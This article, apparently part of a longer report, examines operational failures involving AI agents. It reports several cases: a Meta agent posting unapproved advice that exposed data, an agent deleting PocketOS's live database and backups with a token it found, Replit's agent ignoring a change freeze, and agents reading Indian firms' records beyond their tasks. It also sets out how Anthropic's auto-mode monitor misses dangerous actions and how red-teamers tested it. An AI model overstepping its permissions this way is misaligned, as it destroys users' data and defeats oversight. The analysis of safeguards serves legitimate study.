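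The table shows a possible schedule for a change as harmful as that one. The last column gives the total orders lost if nobody notices the fault until the end of the stage.

| Share of customers | Length of stage | Orders lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 minutes | 1,750 |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 28,000 |
| 25% | 1 hour | 290,500 |
| 100% | No limit | 17,500 more each minute |

A full release would have lost 1.75 million orders in the same 100 minutes. Most of the reduction in lost orders comes from noticing the fault in the first stage, which would have been easy with a fault this large. One percent of customers would normally place about 177 orders a minute, and the fault would have cut that to about two.

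Smaller faults can be lost in random variation. The number of orders in a given period typically varies by about its square root, so in ten minutes the 1% group would place about 1,770 orders, give or take 42. A fault that puts off one buyer in a hundred would reduce that by only 18, too few to distinguish from chance. The stage would have to last about eight and a half hours before the loss reached three times the usual variation, and by then the fault would have prevented about 900 orders.

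A full release would also lose about 900 orders before the fault stood out from random variation, but this would take only about five minutes. A small first stage therefore reduces losses only after a fault becomes visible, while staff react. If they need half an hour to stop this fault, the full release will lose another 5,300 orders, and the 1% stage will lose another 53.

In practice the full release would do worse than this, because it leaves no customers on the old version to compare with. Orders rise and fall by much more than 1% over a day, so staff could not easily tell whether a slight dip came from a fault or from the usual lunchtime change in orders.

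Staged release has to cover settings as well as code. Some companies release code in stages but send new settings everywhere at once, because changing a number seems less risky than changing a program. Google's YouTube outage began that way, and Amazon's failure of 5 March may have too.

Some changes are also hard to release in stages. If all customers share one database, a change to its structure affects everyone at once. A setting that fails only under heavy traffic may pass every stage in a quiet week in March and break the site in November. Urgent repairs can't always wait 100 minutes either, so it is safer to restore the old version first and put the repaired one through the stages later.

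### An answer on Meta's forum

The error at Meta began with an ordinary question. The Information broke the story, based on internal messages and an incident report:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum.
2. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum, where the employee could read it. The engineer had not approved this.
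4. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. For about two hours, engineers could open systems containing company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

The agent was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent's answer was meant only for the engineer who asked for it.

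Meta rated the incident "SEV1", the second-highest level on its scale. Amazon uses the same label for its most severe incidents. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said "no user data was mishandled". A source told The Information there was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* suggests this may have been luck.

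Meta is in a better position to know than LG Uplus was, because the people who could see the data were its own employees, using company accounts. If the systems kept full access logs, Meta could check who had opened what. But it did not disclose how it had checked, how many employees could see the data or how many users were in it. It is also unclear who noticed the problem, so the two hours cannot be divided into the time taken to detect it and the time taken to stop it.

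Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach, so one bad answer was probably not enough to cause it. Perhaps a permission was already too broad, or a check that should have blocked the change was missing.

Some headlines called the agent "rogue", a word that fits only its posting without approval. Requiring approval before it could post would have prevented that, for example by letting the agent write drafts that only the engineer could publish. The engineer might still have glanced at the draft, found it plausible and posted it.

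### The person in between

A common safeguard is to have a person approve an AI's suggestion before it is carried out, and both companies in effect had this. It failed partly because the person deciding whether to follow the advice was the one who needed it. People usually ask how to change a setting because they do not know, so they are badly placed to recognise a wrong answer.

The Meta employee followed the advice despite knowing that it came from a machine. The post was labelled as such, and Clayton said the employee's reply on the forum showed that they had understood this. A label like that can prompt readers to be careful, but it doesn't identify what to check. Researchers have also found in many settings that people tend to trust automated advice too much.

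In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the AI safety executive Nik Kairinos said the agent had not needed special access to cause a breach: "It just needed a human to trust its output." Many companies restrict what their agents can do, but even an agent that can only give advice may affect any system its readers can change.

In November Matt Garman, the head of AWS, proposed in a blog post about AI safety in general that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*). Giving the agent the same permissions as the engineer would not have prevented the breach at Meta, since the engineer was presumably allowed to post on the forum. Stricter limits could have kept the agent from posting, but the employee who made the harmful change used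 their own permissions.

### People give bad advice too

Clayton pointed out that a human could have given the same wrong answer. The Verge replied that a human might have tested the answer and used better judgement before sharing it. Both points are plausible, but neither company has published how often its agents and its engineers are wrong.

The largest errors in these cases support Clayton. As far as anyone has reported, one person made the configuration change of 5 March. The missed server at Knight and the wrong unit at Bithumb were also each one person's mistake. An Amazon engineer who had read the outdated wiki without an AI tool might have made the same mistake. However, Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the wiki did not state the advice explicitly. If so, someone reading the page might have noticed that it did not quite answer the question, while the tool's answer may have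 hidden the gap.

An agent that is right more often than people can still lead to more bad changes if staff ask it more questions. Suppose staff ask their colleagues 1,000 questions a month, get 40 wrong answers and catch half of them, so they make 20 bad changes. An agent gives only 20 wrong answers to the same questions, but staff trust it more and catch only a quarter of them, so they make 15 bad changes. Because the agent answers at once and never seems annoyed, staff may start to ask it 3,000 questions a month, and they would then make 45 bad changes.

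Some of those extra questions may still be worth asking the agent, because staff might otherwise have guessed the answers and been wrong more often. Whether the agent does more good than harm depends on what people would have done without it and on whether they ask it about riskier things than they would have tried alone.

As in Anthropic's shop, one weakness in an agent can affect everyone who uses it. An agent that relies on an outdated wiki page may give the same wrong answer to every team that asks, whereas a colleague may remember that the system changed last year. But correcting that page could fix the answer for everyone, while a colleague with a mistaken belief may keep sharing it for years. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance after the incident. It could also put an expiry date on each wiki page and keep its AI tools from using an expired page until someone confirms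 it.

Clayton's reply is a better defence of the agent than of Meta. If people and agents both give bad advice, a single employee acting on it should not be able to expose user data for two hours. Clayton said that the breach would not have happened if the employee had known better or "did other checks". Software could have made one of those checks by working out who would gain access to what before the change to permissions took effect. If a change would let 3,000 more employees open user data, the software can display that number and hold the change until the team responsible for the data agrees. That team has less reason than whoever asked the question to want the answer to be right.

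## PocketOS: a database and its backups deleted in nine seconds, 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on software for a small company called PocketOS deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. Car-rental firms use PocketOS to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, and the next morning they had no record of the customers arriving at their counters.

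This incident tested rollback, though it was neither a pricing error nor a leak. Recovering from a wrong price or a corrupted customer record also depends on rollback, because a shop can restore yesterday's prices only if it still has a copy of them.

### The deletion

Most of the details come from the founder, Jer Crane, who blamed his suppliers and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote about it. In Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the events run as follows:

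1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment.
2. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
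4. It sent Railway a single command with that token. The volume held the live database, and Railway's software deleted it.

Crane's post places the deletion on 24 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. A model produces this kind of explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the error. But Crane says the rules were in the agent's instructions, and they did not prevent the deletion.

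### Why one command was enough

Crane had created the access token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed. But he admitted that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

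Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one environment of a project. A token for the test environment alone should not have reached the live database. But none of these types is limited to one kind of command, such as managing domains, so a token for the live environment alone could probably still have deleted its volumes.

Railway also carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Engineers discussing the case on Hacker News pointed out that an agent would have answered "yes" to a prompt. A request sent to a person's phone or email, which Crane also suggested, would work better, provided the agent couldn't answer that too. A rate limit would not have helped, because the agent needed only one command and Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 an hour.

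The backups disappeared because Railway kept them on the same volume as the database. Railway had warned about this in its documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a customer had asked about the same weakness because they were worried about accidentally wiping the live volume while clearing test data.

Another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one with the live data. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

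### Three days until the data came back

Crane reported the deletion to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the damage was already complete. The deletion counts as a single wrong action in the damage formula, so a faster alarm or a kill switch would have made no difference. The loss depended on how much PocketOS could restore.

The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in those three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

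When Crane wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The disruption therefore lasted up to three days.

Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He does not say which copy Railway used. PocketOS then probably had to combine two databases, because the recovered one ended on Friday afternoon and the rental firms had since been adding bookings to the old one.

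### What Railway changed

In August 2025, Railway had introduced a safeguard that gave customers 48 hours to recover a volume they had deleted through its website (Railway, 2025). This would have spared PocketOS the weekend's disruption, but the command that the agent used bypassed the delay.

Railway extended the delay to that command within a week (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also began to delay the deletion of backups, and in mid-May it added a way to restore a database to any chosen moment.

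Customers could still lose data because the 48 hours applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. A customer who had replaced a database volume in May learned this in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). Backups were also optional, so customers who had not set them up might have had none.

The delay can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the customer meirelon repeated a deletion several times because the volume was still visible during the 48-hour delay. An agent could make the same mistake and might look for a more drastic command. A clear status such as "deletion scheduled for Sunday at 15:00" would help both people and agents.

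### Instructions and permissions

A similar deletion happened in July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was testing the AI agent of Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. The agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still make them.

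Both agents had instructions not to do what they did. Withholding a permission blocks an action even when the model fails to follow its instructions. An agent working in a test environment can have its own access token that works only there and cannot delete anything. The owner also has to keep more powerful tokens off the computer where the agent works, because the agent can use any token it finds.

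Railway now recommends connecting agents through a service with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects the user selects. An agent could still misuse a permitted tool, or ignore the service and use a token from a file, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

Narrow permissions are somewhat inconvenient, since the agent has to stop and ask whenever a job needs more access. The inconvenience seems minor enough to accept for deletions in a live system, which are rare.

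### How rollback works

A snapshot records all the data at one moment. To save space, many systems store only what has changed and rely on the original disk for the rest. This kind of snapshot can undo a bad update but may be useless if the disk is gone. A company therefore also needs a complete copy stored elsewhere that the agent's access token cannot reach.

Log replay recovers changes made after the last snapshot, using a log of every change to the database. If the last snapshot dates from 03:00 and an error happened at 14:00, the system loads the snapshot and repeats the logged changes up to 13:59:59. Railway's version reaches back about four weeks, but a company has to switch it on before the error. PocketOS's backup copy was three months old. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to practise restoring a copy and to record how long it took and how old the copy was.

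Delayed deletion, by contrast, leaves the data in place during the delay. In the design Abdelwahab describes, the software marks the volume and schedules its deletion. If the owner cancels before the scheduled time, the volume returns to use with all its data. The company has to store the volume for two more days.

If nobody can reverse an action, a compensating action can offset it, as when a shop refunds a payment. Database researchers have long used this idea in "sagas", which split a long job into steps and pair each step with an action that offsets it. A travel program that has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

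The system often has to prepare to undo an action before taking it. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working at once, saves a copy of a database before deleting it, because nobody can reconstruct the contents afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a compensating action can also fail. For example, a refund might go to a closed account.

### Restoring a price table

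Suppose a shop keeps 20,000 prices in its database, and at 14:00 a pipeline overwrites 3,000 of them with wrong ones. Staff notice the overwrite at 14:40. By then customers have placed 500 orders, 100 of them at wrong prices, and staff have corrected 50 prices by hand without realising more were wrong.

The quickest repair would be to restore the whole database to 13:59, but this would also erase all 500 orders, which customers have already paid for. PocketOS had the same problem with firms that were no longer in its database but that Stripe was still billing.

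It is safer to restore only the prices:

1. Stop the pipeline, so that it cannot upload the wrong prices again.
2. Create a second database showing the data as it was at 13:59, and leave the live one alone.
3. Copy back the 2,950 prices that nobody has corrected since.
4. Check a sample, then restart the pipeline once its fault is fixed.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested both approaches on small text files. In each test, a program edited a file, someone else then changed it, and the researchers tried to remove only the program's edit. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later change in all eight tests. Merging the versions kept the later change in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the merging program left the file as it was for a person to sort out.

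With practice, the shop could restore its prices in minutes. The 100 orders need separate treatment:

| Orders at a wrong price | Number | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too low, still in the warehouse | 60 | Cancel and refund, or offer the right price |
| Too low, already dispatched | 10 | Usually accept the loss, unless the price was so absurd that the law might help, as MediaWorld hoped |
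| Too high | 30 | Refund the difference |

If each of the 90 refunds takes four minutes, staff will need six hours. Software would be faster, but it could pay somebody twice. If the connection fails after the payment company has sent a refund but before confirming it, the software may try again. The shop can prevent a second payment by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment company can recognise a repeated request.

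The wrong prices may also have spread to comparison sites or to rivals' repricing software, where the shop's rollback has no effect. Waghmare and Sufi define an action as fully restorable only if no outsider has seen the changed data or acted on it. A wrong price on a public website may no longer meet that condition within seconds.

### Tests of undo for AI agents

Undo steps are harder to write for an AI agent because nobody can list its actions in advance. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any form of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

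*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built to repair faults in cloud systems. Before each attempt, the agents record the cloud system's state. They then run up to 20 commands and measure the severity of the problem with a weighted count of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If the severity has increased, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. The agents' software blocks commands that can't be undone or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

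STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try another. Their guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, but a shop's customers keep placing orders during a repair.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested undo on simulated retail customer service. They made the agent's actions fail at random, sometimes after the action had already taken effect. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or half-undone actions behind. With a 30% chance of a fault at each action, the results on 30 tasks were:

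| Recovery method | Clean successes |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% |
| Returning to a saved state and repeating the work | 53% |
| Six other methods, including ordinary sagas | 0–7% |

The top two differ by a single task, so this test does not show that Atomix recovers better than the simpler method. Faults are also much rarer in normal use, and the test used GPT-4.1, now an old model. Newer models might recover from more of the faults by themselves.

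Atomix has a clearer advantage with actions that nobody can undo. For example, it holds an email until the rest of the task has succeeded. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. Returning an agent to a saved state cannot recall an email, and the agent may send it again if the system has no record of sending it. *AgentRewind* (2026) deals with a related problem by letting the agent keep information from failed attempts, so that it can try something else after a rollback.

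*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) takes undo decisions away from the language model. Ordinary software logs each action, and if a later step fails permanently, it runs the undo action paired with each logged action, in reverse order. On complex problems, this was at least 1.5 times as fast and as economical as letting a language model plan the recovery, and in some cases 8 times or more.

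RAC assumes that an action with no paired undo has no side effects, a simplification that Perera and colleagues acknowledge but that could be dangerous. Railway's deletion command had no undo in April, so RAC would have treated it as harmless and skipped it during a rollback. It would be safer to require approval for any action without a paired undo, unless it only reads data.

These systems depend on somebody labelling each action correctly, and the right label is not always obvious. *CoAgent* counts a payment as irreversible, whereas *Atomix* counts a refundable purchase as reversible at a cost. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use and judged 115 irreversible, which is more than half of the tools that change anything. Their labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, agreed with 75, and rated most of the others as harder to undo than the draft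 had.

None of these methods can undo a leak like those at the phone companies. For less sensitive messages, a short delay may prevent most of the harm. A shop could hold its order confirmations for ten minutes and cancel them if a pricing alarm goes off, though some customers would wonder whether their order had gone through.

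## How well people catch errors made at machine speed

Holding order confirmations for ten minutes helps only if somebody notices the wrong price within that time. Approval thresholds and many alarms also depend on people noticing errors. A company can measure how well its staff do this by timing them, or by planting a known error and seeing who catches it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each had to approve or reject one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and about one in seven rejected it.

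### What three reviewers can check

Suppose a shop's automated system issues 1,000 refunds an hour, and three people check them, taking two minutes per refund. Each person can check 30 an hour, so together they check 90, or 9% of the total.

In practice the shop should send the reviewers fewer cases, because refunds don't arrive evenly and a team with no spare time can't clear a backlog. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes at 72 cases an hour and nearly 11 minutes at 85. At 90 an hour the queue grows without limit.

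The shop can now set its approval threshold by sorting last month's refunds by size and finding the amount that 7.2% of them exceeded, say £40. Refunds over £40 then wait for a person to review them. The number of staff determines this threshold, so it may be higher than the shop would like. Reviewing the largest 20% of refunds would take eight or nine people.

The other 928 refunds an hour go out without review. If a fault adds £3 to each of them, the shop loses almost £2,800 an hour, or £67,000 a day, and the reviewers see only the few that the extra £3 pushes over £40. An alarm on the hourly total would help, because if these small refunds normally average £12, the fault would raise their total by a quarter.

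Reviewers could also replace 10 of the 72 large refunds they check each hour with a random sample of small ones. If a fault affected every refund, they would find it in the first small one they checked. If it affected only 1 in 100, they would have a 10% chance of seeing a wrong refund in the first hour and a 91% chance within a day, and they would still have to recognise that it was wrong.

Some risks have little to do with size. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with one command. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) accepted or refused the same permission depending on its scope, the task and the environment. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests setting different rules for different types of action and forbidding some actions entirely.

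Agents can also produce work faster than people can read it. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked about six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked, and 19 in the research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. In interactive sessions, Claude spent around 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Inc. Russia reports that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

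### Ten false alarms for every real one

An alarm directs people to suspicious cases instead of large ones. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 is wrong, and a detector catches 99% of the wrong changes but also flags 1% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 changes:

- 100 are wrong, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 99,900 are right, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or 9%.

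At 1,000 changes an hour, the detector raises about 11 alarms, which one person could review in 22 minutes. But 91% of the alarms are false, so a reviewer who dismisses them all without looking will usually be right and will finish much sooner. If reviewers end up checking only half of the alarms properly, they will catch about half of the errors, however good the detector is.

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of alarms that are real, while catching more errors barely changes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of this trade-off. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks users to approve each command that could change something. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks the riskier actions instead. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then spends longer on anything it has flagged.

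The longer look cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of an agent overstepping its instructions. The table applies these rates to a system in which 1 action in 1,000 is wrong.

| Detector | Real alarms per 100,000 actions | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
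|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, flags 1% of right actions | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every error, flags 1% of right actions | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, flags 0.1% of right actions | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Anthropic's quick check alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Anthropic's full check | 83 | 400 | 17% |

Anthropic also keeps most false alarms away from people. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

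False alarms are most troublesome when errors are isolated, but a malfunction like RepricerExpress's produces many errors at once. If half of the next 1,000 changes are wrong, the 99% detector will raise 495 real alarms and 5 false ones. A shop could therefore send single alarms to a list that staff check when they have time, and phone somebody when the number of alarms jumps.

### Bainbridge's ironies

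The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI agents. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask people to watch for the machine's mistakes.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

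Speed also makes checking difficult. A computer takes over a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, so the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, much as someone reviewing a price of £83.17 can see that it isn't a penny but can't redo a calculation based on 200 rivals' prices.

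Bainbridge also warned that operators lose skills they rarely use. An operator who takes over in an emergency may be out of practice when the job is hardest, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. For rare events she recommended automatic alarms, even "alarms on alarms", but added that too many flashing red lights confuse people. If a failure unfolds within seconds, she wrote, the response has to be automatic, however expensive that is. If that is impossible and the damage would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

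Her paper is an argument based on other people's research, and approving a request is a more active task than watching a dial. But newer experiments have tested how people respond to an AI system's advice and requests, and the results are not much more encouraging.

### Advice that people take for their own

In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how AI agents influence experts. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes it in detail. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it. They made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options.

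The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one of the two options, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agents had had no influence.

Some analysts stated a preference before hearing the agent's. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments to explain at least one choice, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half of those who answered the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

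Following the agent was not a mistake in this experiment, because both options were defensible. The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% otherwise. This effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in the main analysis, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. The experiment covered only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*.

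The agents may even have prevented errors. Three of the 50 analysts made serious mistakes in their methods, compared with six of another 11 who worked without an agent. However, those 11 had chosen not to use one and had less experience on average.

A study published in July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues tested how people respond to AI suggestions that are always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. When they saw the AI's suggestions, they answered more often and their confidence nearly doubled, but their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestions. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

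Putting some trust in an assistant that is right most of the time usually makes sense, so these results exaggerate the harm advice does in everyday work. But they do suggest that a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the reviewer has checked anything.

### What users approve

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless, so these figures alone do not prove carelessness.

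The trial with 1,053 testers gives better evidence, because every tester saw a command that they should have rejected. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which came out three months after the trial, lists a similar decline among developers as a hypothesis, not a finding.

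Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and session length made no difference. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding them as a second layer would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own company's software, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode, so people may do better than this in real work. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

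*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests why approval works so badly. It examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough, and some reports had both problems. Requests typically show a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in that script.

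In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. The true share may well be lower, given how the testers performed.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans come up less often and describe the whole job, but many users may reject them because they want something done differently rather than because they have spotted a danger.

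Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder described an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

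People have fewer chances to step in than they used to, because agents run for longer without asking. A study of Anthropic's staff found that the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. Stepping in may work well when an agent spends an hour on the wrong approach, but nobody could have done so in the nine seconds that the PocketOS incident lasted.

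### The records nobody saw them read

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, warned that AI agents had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations. The agents were taking part in AI companies' research and evaluations and went beyond their assigned tasks. According to Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, they read business records, including personal data, and none of the organisations noticed. A later Business Standard article says "most" were unaware.

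CERT-In learned of the incidents from the AI companies, which had found them in internal reviews. A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited. In one case, agents working with an American company's data reached the systems of a Noida IT firm that worked for that company. In another, agents found a company's passwords stored as plain text.

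CERT-In did not disclose how many organisations or records were involved, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. It is also unclear how long the AI companies took to find the incidents.

The agents used real passwords and access keys that the organisations had left exposed, and a login with a valid password looks much like any other. As far as anyone has reported, the victims' staff did not ignore an alarm. More reviewers would have helped only if the system had shown them something unusual, such as an account reading far more records than normal or connecting from a new place.

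CERT-In advised AI developers to restrict agents with technical network controls instead of relying on instructions. It also recommended that software automatically stop an agent that reaches an outside system or password without authorisation, and that an independent person have the power to shut the agent down.

### People, automated checks or hard limits

Some experts want more human approval, at least for the riskiest actions. Atul Arya, who runs the technology company Blackstraw, told Business Standard that a person must stay involved in "anything consequential or irreversible". But people who catch 14% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's trial, provide little protection and may give everyone else false confidence. The researcher Johannes Walter complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop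 worrying once somebody is looking.

Arya could reply that the testers faced a stream of requests, many of them routine, whereas his rule would produce only a few. Someone who gets two requests a week, each showing how many customers it affects, may well read them properly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also proposes that people would make better decisions if they saw a preview of an action's effects. This is plausible, but Anthropic's trial did not test it.

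Anthropic prefers an automated check, with people handling the exceptions. But this check also makes mistakes, and every user depends on the same one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a vague request to clean something up as permission to overwrite shared work. Users may also find it hard to see why the check allowed an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that current agents often make people choose between repeated permission requests and opaque automated review.

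A company can test the check on thousands of examples and improve it, and the check doesn't get tired. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past Anthropic's check, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. The check also never reads the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something, the way Claudius often persuaded its manager in the office shop. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which will take practice if Bainbridge was right.

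Hard limits, such as a price floor or an access token that cannot delete anything, don't need anyone's attention while the system runs. But a fixed limit can't adjust to the situation, so it may block a clearance sale and still allow a £3 error on every refund. People also get around limits that annoy them. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything.

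A limit does not have to catch every error, though, as long as it keeps the loss affordable. The shop in the refund example could stop its pipeline whenever small refunds exceed £13,000 in an hour. The £3 fault would then run for 56 minutes and cost £2,600, instead of £67,000 over a day. An hour that was 17% busier than usual would also stop the pipeline, and the shop would have to restart it.

Hard limits seem the best place to start for prices and refunds, because software can easily compare an amount with a maximum. A rule for whether an upset customer deserves an exception is much harder to write, and people or an automated check can help more with that decision.

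### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and halt it "in a safe state". The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording on automation bias.

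The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to the text published by DATUREX, a company or public body may not act on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though police and border control may be exempt. If two people worked independently and each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%.

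Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to keep people aware of this bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act does too little about the design and working conditions that encourage it. Anthropic's experiment supports their argument, since many analysts did not realise how much the agent had influenced them. A limit on the number of requests per reviewer would be easier for an inspector to check.

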